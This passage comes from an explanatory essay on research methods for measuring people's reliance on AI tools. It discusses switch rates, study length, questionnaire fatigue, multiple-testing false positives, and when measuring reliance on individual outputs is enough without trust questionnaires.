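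Finding no link between switch rate and delegation would also be informative, because 40 disagreements per person would make the switch rate precise enough to reveal a strong link. If people who switch more also delegate more, that would not prove that reliance measures trust as an attitude, since people who doubt their own ability may do more of both. A company that only wants to forecast what its customers will do may not care why the two are linked.

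### When output-level reliance is enough

More measures make a study longer and more expensive. If participants and the tool are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, it takes about 125 invoices to produce 40 disagreements. At 30 seconds each, the invoices take more than an hour, not counting any questions about permissions or price. Among the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 29 lasted an hour or less in total.

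Answering questions can also tire participants, which makes their answers worse. Kohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeatedly answering a six-item questionnaire about workload raised people's workload by 18%, although a single question had measured it just as well.

Adding measures also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test whether any of five measures predicts any of three choices, they run 15 tests. If no measure actually predicts any choice, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, assuming independent tests and the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the main test in advance.

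Comparability is probably the best reason to keep the existing measures. Many experiments report agreement or switching, and a new study that dropped both would be hard to compare with them. Kohn and colleagues describe the same problem with questionnaires that researchers invent for a single study. The sensible compromise is to keep a standard measure of reliance and add the one measure that matches the decision. For example, a company deciding whether to offer automatic payments needs to measure whether customers choose to permit them, but not how much customers would pay to keep control.

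Measuring reliance on individual outputs is enough when the question is whether people follow them. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors act on correct warnings and override false ones should measure that directly, and it doesn't need a trust questionnaire. The same applies to a developer who randomly assigns people one of two explanations to see which better helps them reject wrong answers. Measuring reliance may also be enough for a company that has already shown, with the same tool and similar users, that reliance predicts the decision it cares about. The company should repeat that check when the tool gains new permissions.
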